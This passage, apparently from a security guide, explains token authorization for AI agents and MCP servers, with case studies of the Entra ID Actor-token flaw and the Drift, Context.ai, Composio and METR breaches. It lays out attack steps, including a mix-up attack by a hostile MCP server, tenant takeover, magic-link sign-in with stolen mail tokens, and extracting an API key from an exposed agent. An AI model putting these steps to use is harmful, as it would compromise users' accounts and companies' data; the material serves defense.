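7. The user's own permission. The person in the "sub" field must have access, at this moment, to this particular mailbox or record.

The service checks the signature first because an attacker can write anything in the other fields. Dana's tokens come from an issuer that serves only her company, so checking the issuer also confirms the tenant. With a shared provider such as Microsoft's Entra ID, the service has to check the tenant's identifier separately.

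Suppose the assistant presents Dana's mail token at five past nine, once to the mail service and once, by mistake, to the customer database.

| Check | Mail service | Customer database |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Passes | Passes |
| Issuer | Passes | Passes, because the database trusts the same provider |
| Tenant | Passes | Passes |
| Audience | Passes | Fails, and the database should stop here |
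| Expiry | Passes, with 55 minutes left | Would pass |
| Scope | Passes for reading, fails for sending | Depends on how the database reads "mail.read" |
| Dana's own permission | Passes for her mailbox, fails for her manager's | Would pass for every record she may see |

Only the audience check is certain to stop the token at the database. The scope check would probably stop it too, since the database doesn't use the scope "mail.read". But many services use plain scope names such as "read", which would be valid at both the mail tool and the database. Without an audience check, the database would then check Dana's permissions and open her customer records to anyone who had copied the token from a badly protected mail tool.

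A reviewer can quickly test whether a service checks its tokens by sending it a valid token issued for another service. Under MCP, the service should return error 401, which means the token is missing or invalid. Error 403 means the token is valid but doesn't cover the action, so a service that returns 403 to another service's token has probably skipped the audience check. The reviewer should also send an expired token and one with a single altered character, and both should get a 401.

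A genuine 403 may mean only that the token lacks a scope the action needs. The Model Context Protocol recommends that the server list the needed scopes in its refusal. The assistant should then request a new token that covers both those scopes and the ones it requested before, so that it keeps the access it still needs. An assistant can therefore accumulate access over a long task, so a builder should decide in advance which scopes the assistant may never request.

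Some services run no checks, because authorization is optional in MCP. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, cites a 2025 Knostic scan of about 2,000 MCP servers, all of which lacked authentication. The share without authentication may have fallen since.

### What arrives beside the token

A valid token doesn't make the rest of the request trustworthy. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) removed sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between calls creates a "handle", such as the number of a draft quote, which the model passes back with its next call. If the server doesn't check who owns the draft, anyone with a valid token can guess handles and open other people's drafts. Under MCP's security guidance, servers must not treat a handle as authentication. The guidance recommends making handles random and storing each one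 under the user ID from the verified token, so that it fails for anyone else.

The same version puts the tool's name in a header, outside the request body. A gateway, a checkpoint in front of many servers, can use the header to allow or refuse the call without reading the body. Servers must reject a request whose header and body don't match. Otherwise an attacker could get a deletion past the gateway by labeling the request "search" in the header.

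### The missing tenant check in Entra ID

In July 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that an old Microsoft interface didn't check whether a token came from the tenant it was being used to access. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) explains how he could have become an administrator of almost any company's Entra ID tenant. The flaw didn't involve AI, but many companies' agents get their tokens from Entra ID, so an agent that inherits its user's access is also exposed to the platform's errors.

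Microsoft's services used undocumented credentials called Actor tokens to call one another on a user's behalf. (These are unrelated to the actor claim in token exchange.) The mail server Exchange, for example, obtained an Actor token from Entra ID and wrapped it in a second token that identified the user. Entra ID signed the inner token, but the outer one was unsigned and marked as such in its header. Any program with an Actor token could therefore name any user of that tenant in the outer token, as often as it liked, for 24 hours.

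Mollema tested the Azure AD Graph API, an older interface for reading and changing a company's directory of users, groups and applications. He replaced the tenant ID in the unsigned outer token with that of another test tenant, where he had no account, and expected the API to reject the token. The API returned a message that the user didn't exist in that tenant, which meant it had accepted the token and looked for the user. When he supplied the ID of a real user, it returned the tenant's data.

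Most of the seven checks would have passed. The inner signature and the issuer were genuine, the audience was right, and the token hadn't expired. The tokens carried no scope to limit the request. The interface could apply a user's own permissions, but Mollema had chosen which user to impersonate. To reject the request, the interface only had to compare the tenant in the signed inner token with the tenant in the unsigned outer one, and it didn't.

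An attacker could have gone from a tenant of his own to control of someone else's:

1. He obtains an Actor token in his own tenant.
2. He looks up the target's tenant ID, which is public.
3. He finds the internal number of any ordinary user there. Microsoft assigned these numbers in sequence, so guessing one would take minutes to hours.
4. He puts that user in an outer token and lists the administrators with their numbers.
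5. He puts an administrator in a new outer token and changes whatever he likes, for instance by creating an administrator account for himself.

Guest accounts offered a faster route. When Dana's company invites a consultant as a guest, its directory stores the consultant's number from her home tenant. An attacker inside Dana's company could read that number, use it to enter the consultant's company, and then repeat the step with that company's guests. Mollema estimated that an attacker could have gathered within minutes the information needed to compromise most tenants in the world, but he tested the individual steps only in his own tenants.

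Customers had almost no way to notice misuse of Actor tokens. Entra ID didn't log when the tokens were issued, services could build the outer tokens without contacting it, and the old interface didn't log reads. Nobody could revoke an Actor token during its 24-hour lifetime, and Microsoft's Conditional Access policies, which can require a second factor or a managed device, didn't apply to it. Mollema wrote that the whole design "never should have existed". Changes to the directory did usually leave an audit entry that combined the administrator's sign-in name with the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange, and Mollema published a search for that pairing.

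Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide on 17 July. On 6 August, Microsoft also stopped applications from using their own credentials to get Actor tokens for the old interface. It published the vulnerability record, *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), on 4 September as CVE-2025-55241, with the maximum severity score of 10.0. Customers did not have to install anything, according to SecurityWeek's *All Microsoft Entra Tenants Were Exposed to Silent Compromise*.

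Microsoft found no abuse in its internal telemetry. Customers can search their own audit logs for changes, but they can't rule out abusive reads, because their logs would look the same either way.

If Dana's company had used Entra ID that July, an intruder with administrator rights could have added his own credentials to an existing application and given it permission to read the company's mail. None of the protections around her assistant would have helped, because her consent, the assistant's narrow scopes and her second factor all depend on directory records that he could have changed.

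Anyone who runs a service for several customers can check for the same error with two test tenants. The tester uses one tenant's token to request data from the other, once for a user who exists there and once for a user who doesn't. The service should refuse both requests in the same way. A reply of "user not found" means the service has accepted the token. The test matters most for older interfaces, which may lack a check that was added to the new one.

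### Why an MCP server must not pass a token on

Dana's assistant often reaches the customer database through an MCP server. The quickest way to write such a server is to have it forward whatever token it receives to the database. Dana sees the right records, and the server needs no credentials of its own. The Model Context Protocol specification calls this token passthrough and forbids it.

In this arrangement the token's audience is the database, so the MCP server can't use the audience to tell whether the token was meant for it. Someone who steals a token can send it to the MCP server and use the server as a relay. The assistant could also send the token directly to the database, bypassing the MCP server's rate limits, request checks and monitoring. If someone breaks into the MCP server, they can use every token that passes through it directly at the database.

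As with the replayed portal token, the database logs the wrong program, recording the assistant instead of the MCP server. The MCP server may also be unable to read the token, and then it can't tell one client from another.

In the permitted design, the assistant gets a token whose audience is the MCP server. The MCP server checks it, then obtains a separate token for the database, for example through token exchange. According to the security guidance, even a server that only relays requests may need controls later, and adding them is easier if the server has had its own audience from the start.

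Decoding a token when it reaches the database shows which design is in use. If its "client_id" is the assistant's, the MCP server is passing tokens through. If its audience is the MCP server and the database accepts it anyway, both the server and the database need fixing.

### Binding a token to one service

An authorization server can write the right audience only if it receives the name of the service. RFC 8707, an OAuth extension, gives the client a field for this called "resource". MCP requires every client to use it:

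1. The assistant calls the MCP server without a token. The server refuses and points to a document that lists its authorization server.
2. The assistant sends Dana's browser to that authorization server, with the MCP server's address in the "resource" field.
3. It sends the same address again when it exchanges the code for a token.
4. The authorization server writes the address into the token's audience.
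5. The MCP server compares the audience with its own address and refuses anything else.

The address must be complete, and clients should give the most specific one they can. If two MCP servers share one web host and the client supplies only the host's name, a token for one server may work at the other. A server that compares addresses exactly may also refuse one over a small difference in spelling, so the MCP text recommends leaving off a final slash.

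The binding works only if the authorization server supports RFC 8707. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* states this condition and requires clients to send the `resource` field regardless. An authorization server that ignores the field may issue a token with a general audience or one meant for another service. A correct MCP server will then reject the token with a 401, and the developer, who sees that sign-in succeeded, may be tempted to turn off the audience check. It is better to configure the audience at the authorization server or switch to one that supports the field.

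The client can't easily notice the mismatch because it isn't supposed to depend on the token's contents. McGuinness, Hanson and Skokan (2026) propose in *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* that the authorization server return the resource with the token so the client can confirm it. Their draft is dated 25 October 2026 and has no formal standing yet.

### Mix-up attacks

An assistant that connects to many MCP servers may deal with many authorization servers, and an attacker can run one of them. In a mix-up attack, he gets the assistant to send him a code that an honest authorization server issued. Suppose Dana adds a free route planner whose MCP server and authorization server both belong to him:

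1. Dana clicks "Connect route planner". The assistant stores its state and verifier and sends her browser to the attacker's authorization server.
2. That server immediately redirects her browser to her company's authorization server. The request carries the assistant's client ID, state and challenge, but it now asks for access to mail.
3. The company's server recognizes her session. If she approved the assistant for mail earlier, it may not show a consent screen. It sends a code to the assistant's usual redirect address.
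4. The assistant finds the state it expected. Its records show that it is connecting the route planner, so it sends the code and the verifier to the attacker's server.
5. The attacker exchanges both for a token to Dana's mail. This is easiest when the assistant is a desktop program with no secret of its own, because the company's server then has no further proof to demand.

The redirect address is genuine, the same browser starts and finishes the flow, and the attacker receives the verifier, so none of the protections against a stolen code stops the attack. The Model Context Protocol's announcement of the July revision's release candidate (2026) described this class of attack as more prevalent in MCP, where one client typically connects to many servers.

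The revision of 28 July 2026 addresses the attack with a field from an OAuth standard, RFC 9207. The authorization server puts its identifier in a field called "iss" in the response that carries the code. The assistant records which issuer it expects before sending Dana to sign in, then compares that with the identifier in the response. In the attack, the assistant has recorded the attacker's server but the response comes from the company's, so the assistant stops without sending the code anywhere.

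A client has to compare the two values exactly, without tidying capital letters or slashes. On a mismatch it must not display the error text in the response, since an attacker may have written it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the cases:

| Does the authorization server advertise that it sends "iss"? | Is "iss" in the response? | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
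| Yes | No | Rejects the response |
| No | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Proceeds |

A gap remains when the "iss" field is neither advertised nor sent. Dana's assistant looks for the advertisement in the attacker's description of his own server, and he can leave it out. Her protection then depends on whether her company's server includes "iss" in its response. The revision only recommends that servers do this, though according to its text a later version is expected to require it. An administrator can check whether the server does by connecting a test account and looking for "iss" in the address the browser returns to.

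The older remedy was to give each authorization server its own redirect address at the client. Lauber (2026), in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, explains that MCP didn't adopt it because MCP now prefers that a client publish a fixed file describing itself and use the file's address as its client ID. A fixed file can't list a redirect address for every server the client may meet. Lauber also warns that some applications will break when upgraded because their redirect page doesn't pass "iss" on to the MCP software. Developers who see new connection failures should pass the value on rather than disable the comparison.

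The issuer check was one of six authorization proposals in the revision. Another ties a client's credentials to the authorization server that issued them. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the client must store them under that issuer's identifier, never use them with another authorization server, and register again if an MCP server moves to a different one. Without this rule, a hostile MCP server could announce a new authorization server and collect the secret that the client uses at the old one. The remaining proposals mostly improve compatibility, for instance by having desktop programs identify themselves as such, so that authorization servers stop refusing redirects to the user's own machine.

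### Three agents in a row

So far one assistant has called one service. Now Dana asks whether the Harlow delivery can move to the 14th. Her assistant passes the question to a logistics agent, which passes part of it to a warehouse agent, which reads the stock database. Each agent exchanges the token it received for a new one before making its call, and the token that reaches the stock database might decode to this:

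```
{
  "iss": "company-identity-provider",
  "sub": "dana-4471",
  "aud": "stock-database",
  "scope": "stock.read",
  "exp": 1794214980,
  "act": {
    "sub": "warehouse-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "logistics-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "sales-assistant" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost "act" identifies the agent making the call, and the most deeply nested one identifies the first agent. Dana remains the subject throughout. The scope has narrowed to reading stock, and the token expires at 9:03.

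Under RFC 8693, the stock database may base its access decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor, here the warehouse agent. The RFC describes the earlier actors as "informational only", so the database can log that the request began with the sales assistant, but it can't refuse the request for having come through the logistics agent.

A company can enforce such a rule in the authorization server, which handles every token exchange. When the warehouse agent exchanges its token, the server can check which agent is making the request and which agent the token lists as the current actor. It can therefore allow the warehouse agent to take work only from the logistics agent, without relying on the nested names. This works as long as every agent uses an authorization server that the company controls.

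The token's history is also easy to lose. A single exchange that returns a token showing only the user can remove the sales assistant from the chain, and the stock database would receive a valid token with no sign of the gap. Prasad and colleagues point out that token exchange permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating the chain. To check for missing actors, a reviewer should run a request through the whole chain, decode the last token, and count the names in it.

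### Whether OAuth can carry the chain

The token exchange standard can preserve the original chain of authorization through the nested actor claim, which Jones and colleagues defined for this purpose in 2020. The record is optional, though, and one careless exchange can drop it. Prakash argued in March 2026 that a token exchange produces a new token with no record of that chain, which is wrong about the standard but closer to the truth about practice.

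In an OAuth chain, the authorization server writes all the names in the token and signs it once. The sales assistant and the logistics agent sign nothing that reaches the stock database, so the database has only the server's record of what they did. If the agents belong to different companies, the database may have no reason to trust that server. To pass on less access than it has, an agent must also request a narrower token from an authorization server.

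Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) lets each holder narrow the token itself. Its chained tokens work like this:

1. Dana's system signs an opening block that lists what the token permits, a spending limit, an expiry time and the greatest number of times agents may pass it on.
2. The sales assistant adds a block, signed with its own key, that identifies the logistics agent, reduces the permissions and gives a reason for the handover.
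3. The logistics agent does the same for the warehouse agent.
4. The stock database checks every signature and every block's limits. A block that tries to add a permission, raise the spending limit or extend the expiry fails.

No agent has to contact an authorization server along the way. Macaroons, a token design from 2014, already let a holder narrow its own credential. But a service could verify a macaroon only with the secret that created it, so every service that checked macaroons could also forge them. AIP builds on an existing token format called Biscuit and uses public keys, which removes that weakness.

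Checking a token was fast in the measurements. A simple AIP token takes 0.049 milliseconds to verify in the Rust version and 0.189 in the Python version. Each added block makes a chained token 340 to 380 bytes longer, but a token with five handovers still takes less than a millisecond to check. In ten runs in which one agent delegated to another, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP accounted for 2.35 milliseconds of an average total of 2,749, or 0.086%.

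These numbers establish how much computation AIP requires, but they don't show that it beats OAuth. Prakash ran everything on one machine and compared AIP with no authentication and with plain signed tokens. He lists a comparison with a real OAuth 2.1 system as future work. He expects the main saving to come from avoiding the trip to the authorization server, but he didn't measure it.

The security test is weaker. AIP rejected all 600 attacks, 100 each of six kinds. Plain signed tokens stopped four kinds but missed two, which were passing a token on too many times and leaving the reason for a handover blank. Both attacks break rules that AIP introduced, so a format without those rules was bound to miss them. Repeating each attack 100 times also adds little when the software gives the same answer every time.

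Prakash acknowledges several gaps in AIP. The first version has no working way to revoke a token, so it relies on tokens expiring in less than an hour. A thief can replay a stolen token until it expires, and an agent that misuses a permission it has been granted will pass every check. His paper compares AIP with ten alternatives on seven properties, and only AIP scores on all of them. However, Prakash chose those properties himself and built AIP for JamJet, a system for running agents.

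Tabata (2026) takes the opposite view in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation. He argues that the July changes contain no fundamentally new ideas and that companies can extend their existing OAuth practices to MCP. Finding the right authorization server, checking who sent a response and tying credentials to their issuer are familiar from ordinary OAuth deployments. The mix-up defense supports his argument, since MCP adopted an existing standard for it.

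But Tabata writes about a client that connects to many servers, while Prakash writes about several agents that pass one task along. Tabata doesn't discuss nested actors or how a service could verify a chain that crosses company boundaries. His argument covers Dana's assistant and its connections to mail and the customer database, but he says little that applies to a warehouse agent belonging to an outside carrier.

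A third option is to fix OAuth itself. Prasad and colleagues define six ways to carry a chain in exchanged tokens without changing the meaning of the subject and actor fields. Three only declare the chain, and the other three make it cryptographically verifiable. Each group includes options to show the full chain, part of it, or only the current actor, because a company may not want an outside service to see the names of all its internal agents.

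For agents inside one company, token exchange is enough if every exchange includes an actor token and the authorization server keeps its own record of every exchange. That record matters more than the nested names because an agent can't shorten it. Neither token exchange nor AIP can reveal a program that an agent handed work to without recording the handoff.

When a chain crosses into another company, the safer design for now is to stop Dana's authority at the boundary. Her assistant can send the outside carrier a question containing only the date and the order number, and the carrier's agent can answer it with its own company's access. If the carrier needs to read Dana's data, she can connect it herself, so that it gets its own token and scope and appears under its own name in the logs.

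## Keeping stored tokens from being stolen and reused

A refresh token for Dana's mailbox has to stay on a server all week so that the assistant can check her mail on Friday night. Her colleagues' tokens are stored there too. If the assistant's developer uses a token broker, the same store also holds tokens for the users of many other agents.

An access token is a bearer token, so a thief who copies one can use it without Dana's password or phone. A thief who copies a refresh token may also need the broker's client credentials to use it, but those can be stored on the same servers.

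### How attackers used Drift's tokens

Drift, a chat agent from Salesloft that companies put on their websites, connects to services such as Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support cases. The security firm Mandiant traced the break-in in which attackers stole tokens from Drift, and Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarizes Mandiant's findings. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes what the attackers did with the tokens.

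1. Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account at GitHub, a service that stores source code. They downloaded code and added a guest user.
2. They got into Drift's environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software.
3. From 8 to 18 August, they used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce systems.
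4. They searched the exported data for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data platform Snowflake.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Salesloft at first thought that only customers with a Salesforce connection were affected. Google then found that the attackers had also used "Drift Email" tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and it advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organizations, so the number that lost data may be smaller.

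Cloudflare (2025), a network company that used Drift on its website, published a timeline of the attack on its Salesforce system. The attackers logged in on 12 August. Over the next days they counted the accounts and users and looked up how many requests Salesforce would allow. On 17 August they copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job. Cloudflare learned of this on 23 August. It searched the same text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, some of them presumably pasted in by customers asking for help. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had used them.

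### From an AI office tool into Vercel

Vercel runs websites and applications for software developers. Context.ai released its AI Office Suite in June 2025, with agents that wrote documents and could act in a user's other applications. The two companies' accounts, Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) and the bulletin that Vercel (2026) closed on 16 October, fit together like this:

1. At least one Vercel employee signed up for the suite with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's Google Workspace settings permitted the grant.
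2. In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment. It called in investigators, told one customer and shut the environment down. The intruder had probably already copied some users' OAuth tokens, which Context.ai learned only in April.
3. The intruder used a stolen token to get into Vercel's Google Workspace and took over the employee's account there.
4. That account led to the employee's Vercel account, and from there into Vercel's internal systems.
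5. The intruder listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts, which often include keys and passwords.

Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, so a review of its suppliers would have missed the connection. A list of the applications its employees had approved would have included Context.ai's application. Vercel published the application's identifier so that other companies could search for it, because the theft may have affected hundreds of users at many organizations.

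Some early accounts greatly overstated how long the intrusion lasted. The security company Trend Micro first dated the compromise of Context.ai to June 2024 and estimated that the whole attack lasted about 22 months. Its revised timeline starts around February 2026, when malware on a Context.ai employee's computer stole passwords and tokens, and places the theft of users' tokens around March. By the corrected dates, the attacker took weeks to get from a small AI tool to Vercel's customers. Context.ai's statement doesn't mention the malware.

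Vercel never gave a total for the affected customers. It first reported a "limited subset" and later a small number of further accounts.

Arcade (2026), a vendor of agent software, describes the Context.ai breach as a confused-deputy problem combined with "token hoarding". The second description fits better, because the intruder could take the tokens and use them himself without tricking Context.ai's software into acting for the wrong person.

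### Composio's connections

Composio is a token broker for AI agents, so its whole business depends on the store. On 21 May 2026 an attacker got in, by a route that Composio (2026) reconstructed in a bulletin last updated on 27 May:

1. The attacker tried many combinations of exploits, with attack patterns generated by a language model, and gained a foothold in an internal AI agent tool. Composio used the tool to watch its infrastructure and report failing connections.
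2. Through that tool the attacker reached the automated systems that repair connections.
3. The attacker registered malicious tools in the sandbox, the closed-off environment where Composio carries out agents' requests, and was eventually able to run any code there.

Composio listed 5,001 exposed GitHub connections, 12 Gmail connections and one to five each for about two dozen other services, many of them its own test accounts. It put the total at about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies it had between 1.4 and 2 million. The attacker probably also had access to a cache containing 5,241 API keys, the strings that customers' programs use to give Composio instructions. Composio deleted those, and then every other key created before the night of 22 May, so products stopped working if customers hadn't replaced their keys in time.

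The attacker got in through the company's own repair tool because the tool had authority over the connections it monitored. An agent that only reports failures needs only read access to error logs. If it can also start repairs, so can anyone who takes control of it.

### When reading mail is enough to sign in

Composio later warned of another route. The attacker had stolen Gmail tokens belonging to some of its employees and used them to get into secondary systems that accepted magic links. A magic link is a one-time web link that a service sends by email, and whoever opens it is signed in. With Dana's mail token, the method would be:

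1. The thief enters Dana's address on the sign-in page of some other service she uses and asks for a link.
2. The service emails the link to Dana.
3. The thief reads the message with the stolen token and opens the link.
4. The service starts a session for Dana in the thief's browser.

A thief with a token that can read mail can use it to sign in to other services that email magic links. Dana's Monday token seemed relatively safe to lose because it could only read mail and expired at ten o'clock. But a thief who used it to get a magic link at 9:55 would have a session that lasts as long as the other service allows, with whatever permissions Dana has there. Emailed recovery codes have the same weakness.

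Neither Vercel nor Context.ai explains how one token led to control of an employee's account, but a token with "Allow All" permissions may well have been able to read mail.

Composio recommends turning magic links off for secondary systems. A service that keeps them should ask for a second factor after the link. Filtering sign-in messages out of what the assistant sees won't help against theft, because a thief with the token can call the mail service directly. Connecting the assistant to a mailbox that doesn't receive these messages, such as a shared address for orders, is safer. A sign-in email that a user didn't request is a warning sign, and the user should report it even if nothing else seems wrong.

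### Binding the token to a key

All three thefts relied on bearer tokens or keys that work for anyone. A sender-constrained token works only together with a secret key held by the client it was issued to. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *RFC 9449*, define a way to do this called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). For Dana's mail it would work like this:

1. The assistant creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, which can sign messages, and gives out the public key, which can only check signatures.
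2. When it exchanges the authorization code for tokens, it attaches a "proof", a small signed block that contains the public key.
3. The authorization server checks the proof and writes a fingerprint of the public key into the access token.
4. For every request to the mail service, the assistant signs a new proof and sends it with the token.
5. The mail service checks the proof and compares its key with the fingerprint in the token.

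A decoded proof for one request might look like this invented example, with the header first:

```
{
  "typ": "dpop+jwt",
  "alg": "ES256",
  "jwk": (the assistant's public key)
}
{
  "jti": "e7Rk2pVx...",
  "htm": "GET",
  "htu": (the mail service's address for messages),
  "iat": 1794214920,
  "ath": "fQ93Lm..."
}
```

The fields "htm" and "htu" give the method and address of the request, and "iat" gives the time the assistant made the proof, here 9:02. The "ath" field is a hash of the access token, so nobody can attach the proof to a different token. The random value in "jti" lets the mail service recognize a proof it has seen before. The service verifies the signature with the key in the header, then checks that the method, address and hash match and that the proof is recent. It also compares the key with the fingerprint in the token's "cnf" field. If any check fails, it refuses the request.

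A thief who copies the token from a database can't make a proof. A thief who captures a complete request gets a proof that works only briefly and only for that method and address. DPoP also helps protect against a hostile MCP server, because the server's owner can't use a token sent by Dana's assistant at any other service that checks the binding.

An attacker who temporarily controls the client could still sign proofs with future dates and take them away to use later. To prevent this, a server can require each proof to contain a nonce, an unpredictable value that the server issued recently.

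### What DPoP would have changed

How much DPoP protects stored tokens depends on where the broker keeps the private keys. Drift's attackers took secrets from environment variables as well as tokens, and if those secrets had included the private keys, DPoP would have added almost nothing. A broker can keep the keys in a separate service that signs proofs on request and never releases the keys. If Drift had done this, the attackers would have had to send every request through Drift's own systems, and the stolen tokens they used from rented servers would have failed. The same would have been true of the tokens taken from Context.ai, if Google had checked the tokens' binding to their keys.

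Composio's attacker could run code where the tools ran. Fett and colleagues say DPoP itself has no feasible defense against hostile code inside a browser application, because that code can sign proofs just as the application does. A sandbox that can request signatures has the same weakness. Binding would have stopped the attacker from using the GitHub tokens elsewhere, but the attacker could still have used the connections from inside until Composio cut off access.

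A broker also tends to store refresh tokens in one place and use access tokens in another. When the client has no credentials of its own, DPoP binds both tokens to one key, so the key has to be reachable from both places. *Separating DPoP Bindings for Access and Refresh Tokens* (Rosomakho and Weith, 2025) proposed using two keys, but that version of the draft expired in April 2026.

### How far providers support it

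The authorization server, the client and the service that receives the token must all support DPoP, and Baier and Allen (2023) point out in *IdentityServer 6.3 and DPoP Support* that each needs code changes. A service that does not support DPoP will most likely ignore the fingerprint and accept the token as an ordinary bearer token. Fett and colleagues note that this makes a gradual upgrade easier. It also means a company can turn on DPoP at its identity provider and still get no protection at the mail service.

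Identity software has been the fastest to add support for DPoP. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that both Okta and Auth0 support it for developers. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, offered it as a preview for several versions and began officially supporting it in October 2025, according to Graziano's *Official Support for DPoP in Keycloak 26.4* (2025).

The companies that hold the mail and files have done less. Google binds only the refresh token, according to its *DPoP Adoption Guide*. The access token in the guide's sample reply still has the type "Bearer" and lasts 3,599 seconds, so a stolen copy works from anywhere for up to an hour. Applications that run entirely in a browser can't use the feature directly, because Google requires a client secret. Google also rejects the old nonce when a client moves from its first exchange to a refresh, so the client must sign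 a new proof and try again.

Microsoft has its own kind of proof-of-possession token. As of July 2025, Microsoft's *Proof-of-Possession (PoP) tokens* offered a ready-made validator only for Microsoft's own web services. A developer whose MCP server accepts tokens from Entra ID would therefore have had to write one.

Google binds the refresh token, which is the reverse of what the standard, RFC 9449, does for a client with its own credentials, such as a broker. Under the standard, the server binds that client's access token but not its refresh token, because the client must already authenticate to use the refresh token. Curity's *DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession)*, the manual for another authorization server, follows the standard and argues that binding the refresh token would add no security.

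That is true as long as the thief doesn't have the client's credentials. If the credentials are a fixed string stored on the same servers as the tokens, the thief may well get both, but he can't copy a private key out of a signing service. So Google's extra binding is worth the trouble for a broker. Binding both tokens would be best, but Google doesn't support that yet.

### Limiting where a token works

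The attackers tried a stolen token on the Salesforce system of Okta, a Drift customer. The attempts failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Of the defenses in the three breaches, only this one was directly tested, since the attackers had a genuine token and the address restriction alone kept them out.

To restrict tokens to approved IP addresses, Okta had to route its employees through a private network so that their addresses were predictable, and many of its suppliers don't offer the setting. CyberScoop describes the configuration as manual and laborious, and says it needs input from every vendor in the chain. After the breach, Composio turned on a similar restriction for its customers, based on the addresses each had used in the previous two weeks. The restriction then blocked valid keys from customers on a VPN or a changing address.

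An IP address list works better for a broker than for Dana's laptop, because a broker's servers have fixed addresses. Salesloft published the addresses Drift uses and advised customers to treat any successful Drift connection from another address as suspect. An address list would not have stopped Composio's attacker from sending requests from inside the sandbox.

Salesforce now requires controls of this kind from its partners. Its *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* sets deadlines for any partner application that more than two customers use in production, and Salesforce threatens to suspend applications that miss them. To comply, Docusign (2026), which makes electronic signature software, says it is adding PKCE, refresh token rotation, a 30-day limit on unused refresh tokens, and address lists for refresh tokens, but it doesn't list DPoP.

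### Short lifetimes, rotation and narrow scopes

One-hour access tokens would have made the attack on Cloudflare harder to prepare. The attackers logged in several times over five days, and with access tokens alone they would have had to steal a new one each time. The short lifetime would not have protected the support cases from an attacker who already knew what he wanted, because the export took three minutes.

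Refresh tokens undo much of this benefit unless the authorization server rotates them, issuing a new refresh token each time the client uses one and canceling the old one. Suppose a thief copies Dana's refresh token and uses it on Thursday. When the assistant presents the same token on Friday night, the server can tell from the reuse that two parties have copies and cancel both parties' tokens. If the assistant uses the token first, the server can detect the thief's attempt in the same way.

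Rotation can also cause false alarms. An assistant that runs two jobs at once may present the same refresh token twice, and one that loses its network connection may never receive the replacement. Either event can look like theft and force Dana to reconnect. The usual fix is to let only one component refresh each connection, which is easier when a broker handles the refreshes.

After the breach, Cloudflare decided to replace its integration secrets every week. The attackers exported data about 109 hours after their first login, so a weekly replacement at a random time would have had about a two-in-three chance of happening between the two. The replacement would have helped only if the attackers could no longer read the store where the new secret was kept.

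Narrow permissions would have helped more there. Cloudflare used Drift to let visitors to its website get in touch, which doesn't seem to require access to every support case. Its Drift connection had its own user account in Salesforce, so an administrator could probably have limited what that account could open. At Vercel, a rule against broad grants to unapproved applications would have blocked the employee's "Allow All" grant, so Context.ai would not have held the token. Narrow scopes protect mail less well, because read permission is enough to collect a magic link.

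### Keeping the token away from the model

A vault holds the tokens and uses them without showing them to the agent. When Dana asks about Harlow's delivery date, the model requests a search of her mail. Ordinary code passes the request and her user ID to the vault, which adds her token, sends the request to the mail service and returns only the messages. The token never appears in the prompt, the conversation log or the environment where the model runs code, so nobody can talk the model into revealing it.

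METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had an API key stolen because it lacked this separation (METR, 2026). In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal server behind a dashboard written largely by AI. The dashboard was meant to require a Google sign-in, but a fault silently disabled the check and left the dashboard open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it, asked an agent for its API key and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 of model credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

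METR was used to heavy usage and spurious errors from its own tests, so the extra traffic didn't stand out. There was also no way to set a spending limit on the stolen key. The attacker had added his own login key to the server, so a vault on the same machine might only have delayed him. The stolen key needed to be stored where the server could use it but not read it.

A vault would not have stopped the theft of tokens from Drift or Context.ai, because the attackers broke into the cloud environment and didn't need to get the tokens through a model. Composio was a kind of vault for its customers' agents. This protected customers from an agent that gives away its own tokens, but it also put everyone's connections within reach of one intruder. A broker replaces many small token stores, some as carelessly secured as METR's dashboard, with one large store that attracts skilled attackers.

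The vault's interface needs as much care as its storage. Composio once let customers turn off token masking, and a program with an API key could then read the tokens. Since the breach, the company has hidden access tokens from everyone. Someone with a stolen API key could still ask the broker to read a user's mail, so the keys also need restrictions on which addresses can use them. Composio plans to show each key only when a customer creates it.

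Vercel customers could mark an environment variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading it back, or leave it in a form that Vercel's systems could decrypt for display. In Vercel's breach, the intruder read variables of the second kind, and the company advised customers to replace them. People seldom need to see a token again after storing it, so a vault should have no function that displays one.

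### Letting customers hold the encryption keys

Composio also plans to let customers keep their own encryption keys. The broker would store only encrypted tokens and ask the customer's key service to decrypt one each time an agent needed it. Someone who copied the broker's database, a backup or a cache could not use the tokens in it. Dana's company could also refuse all further decryption requests without waiting for the broker to act.

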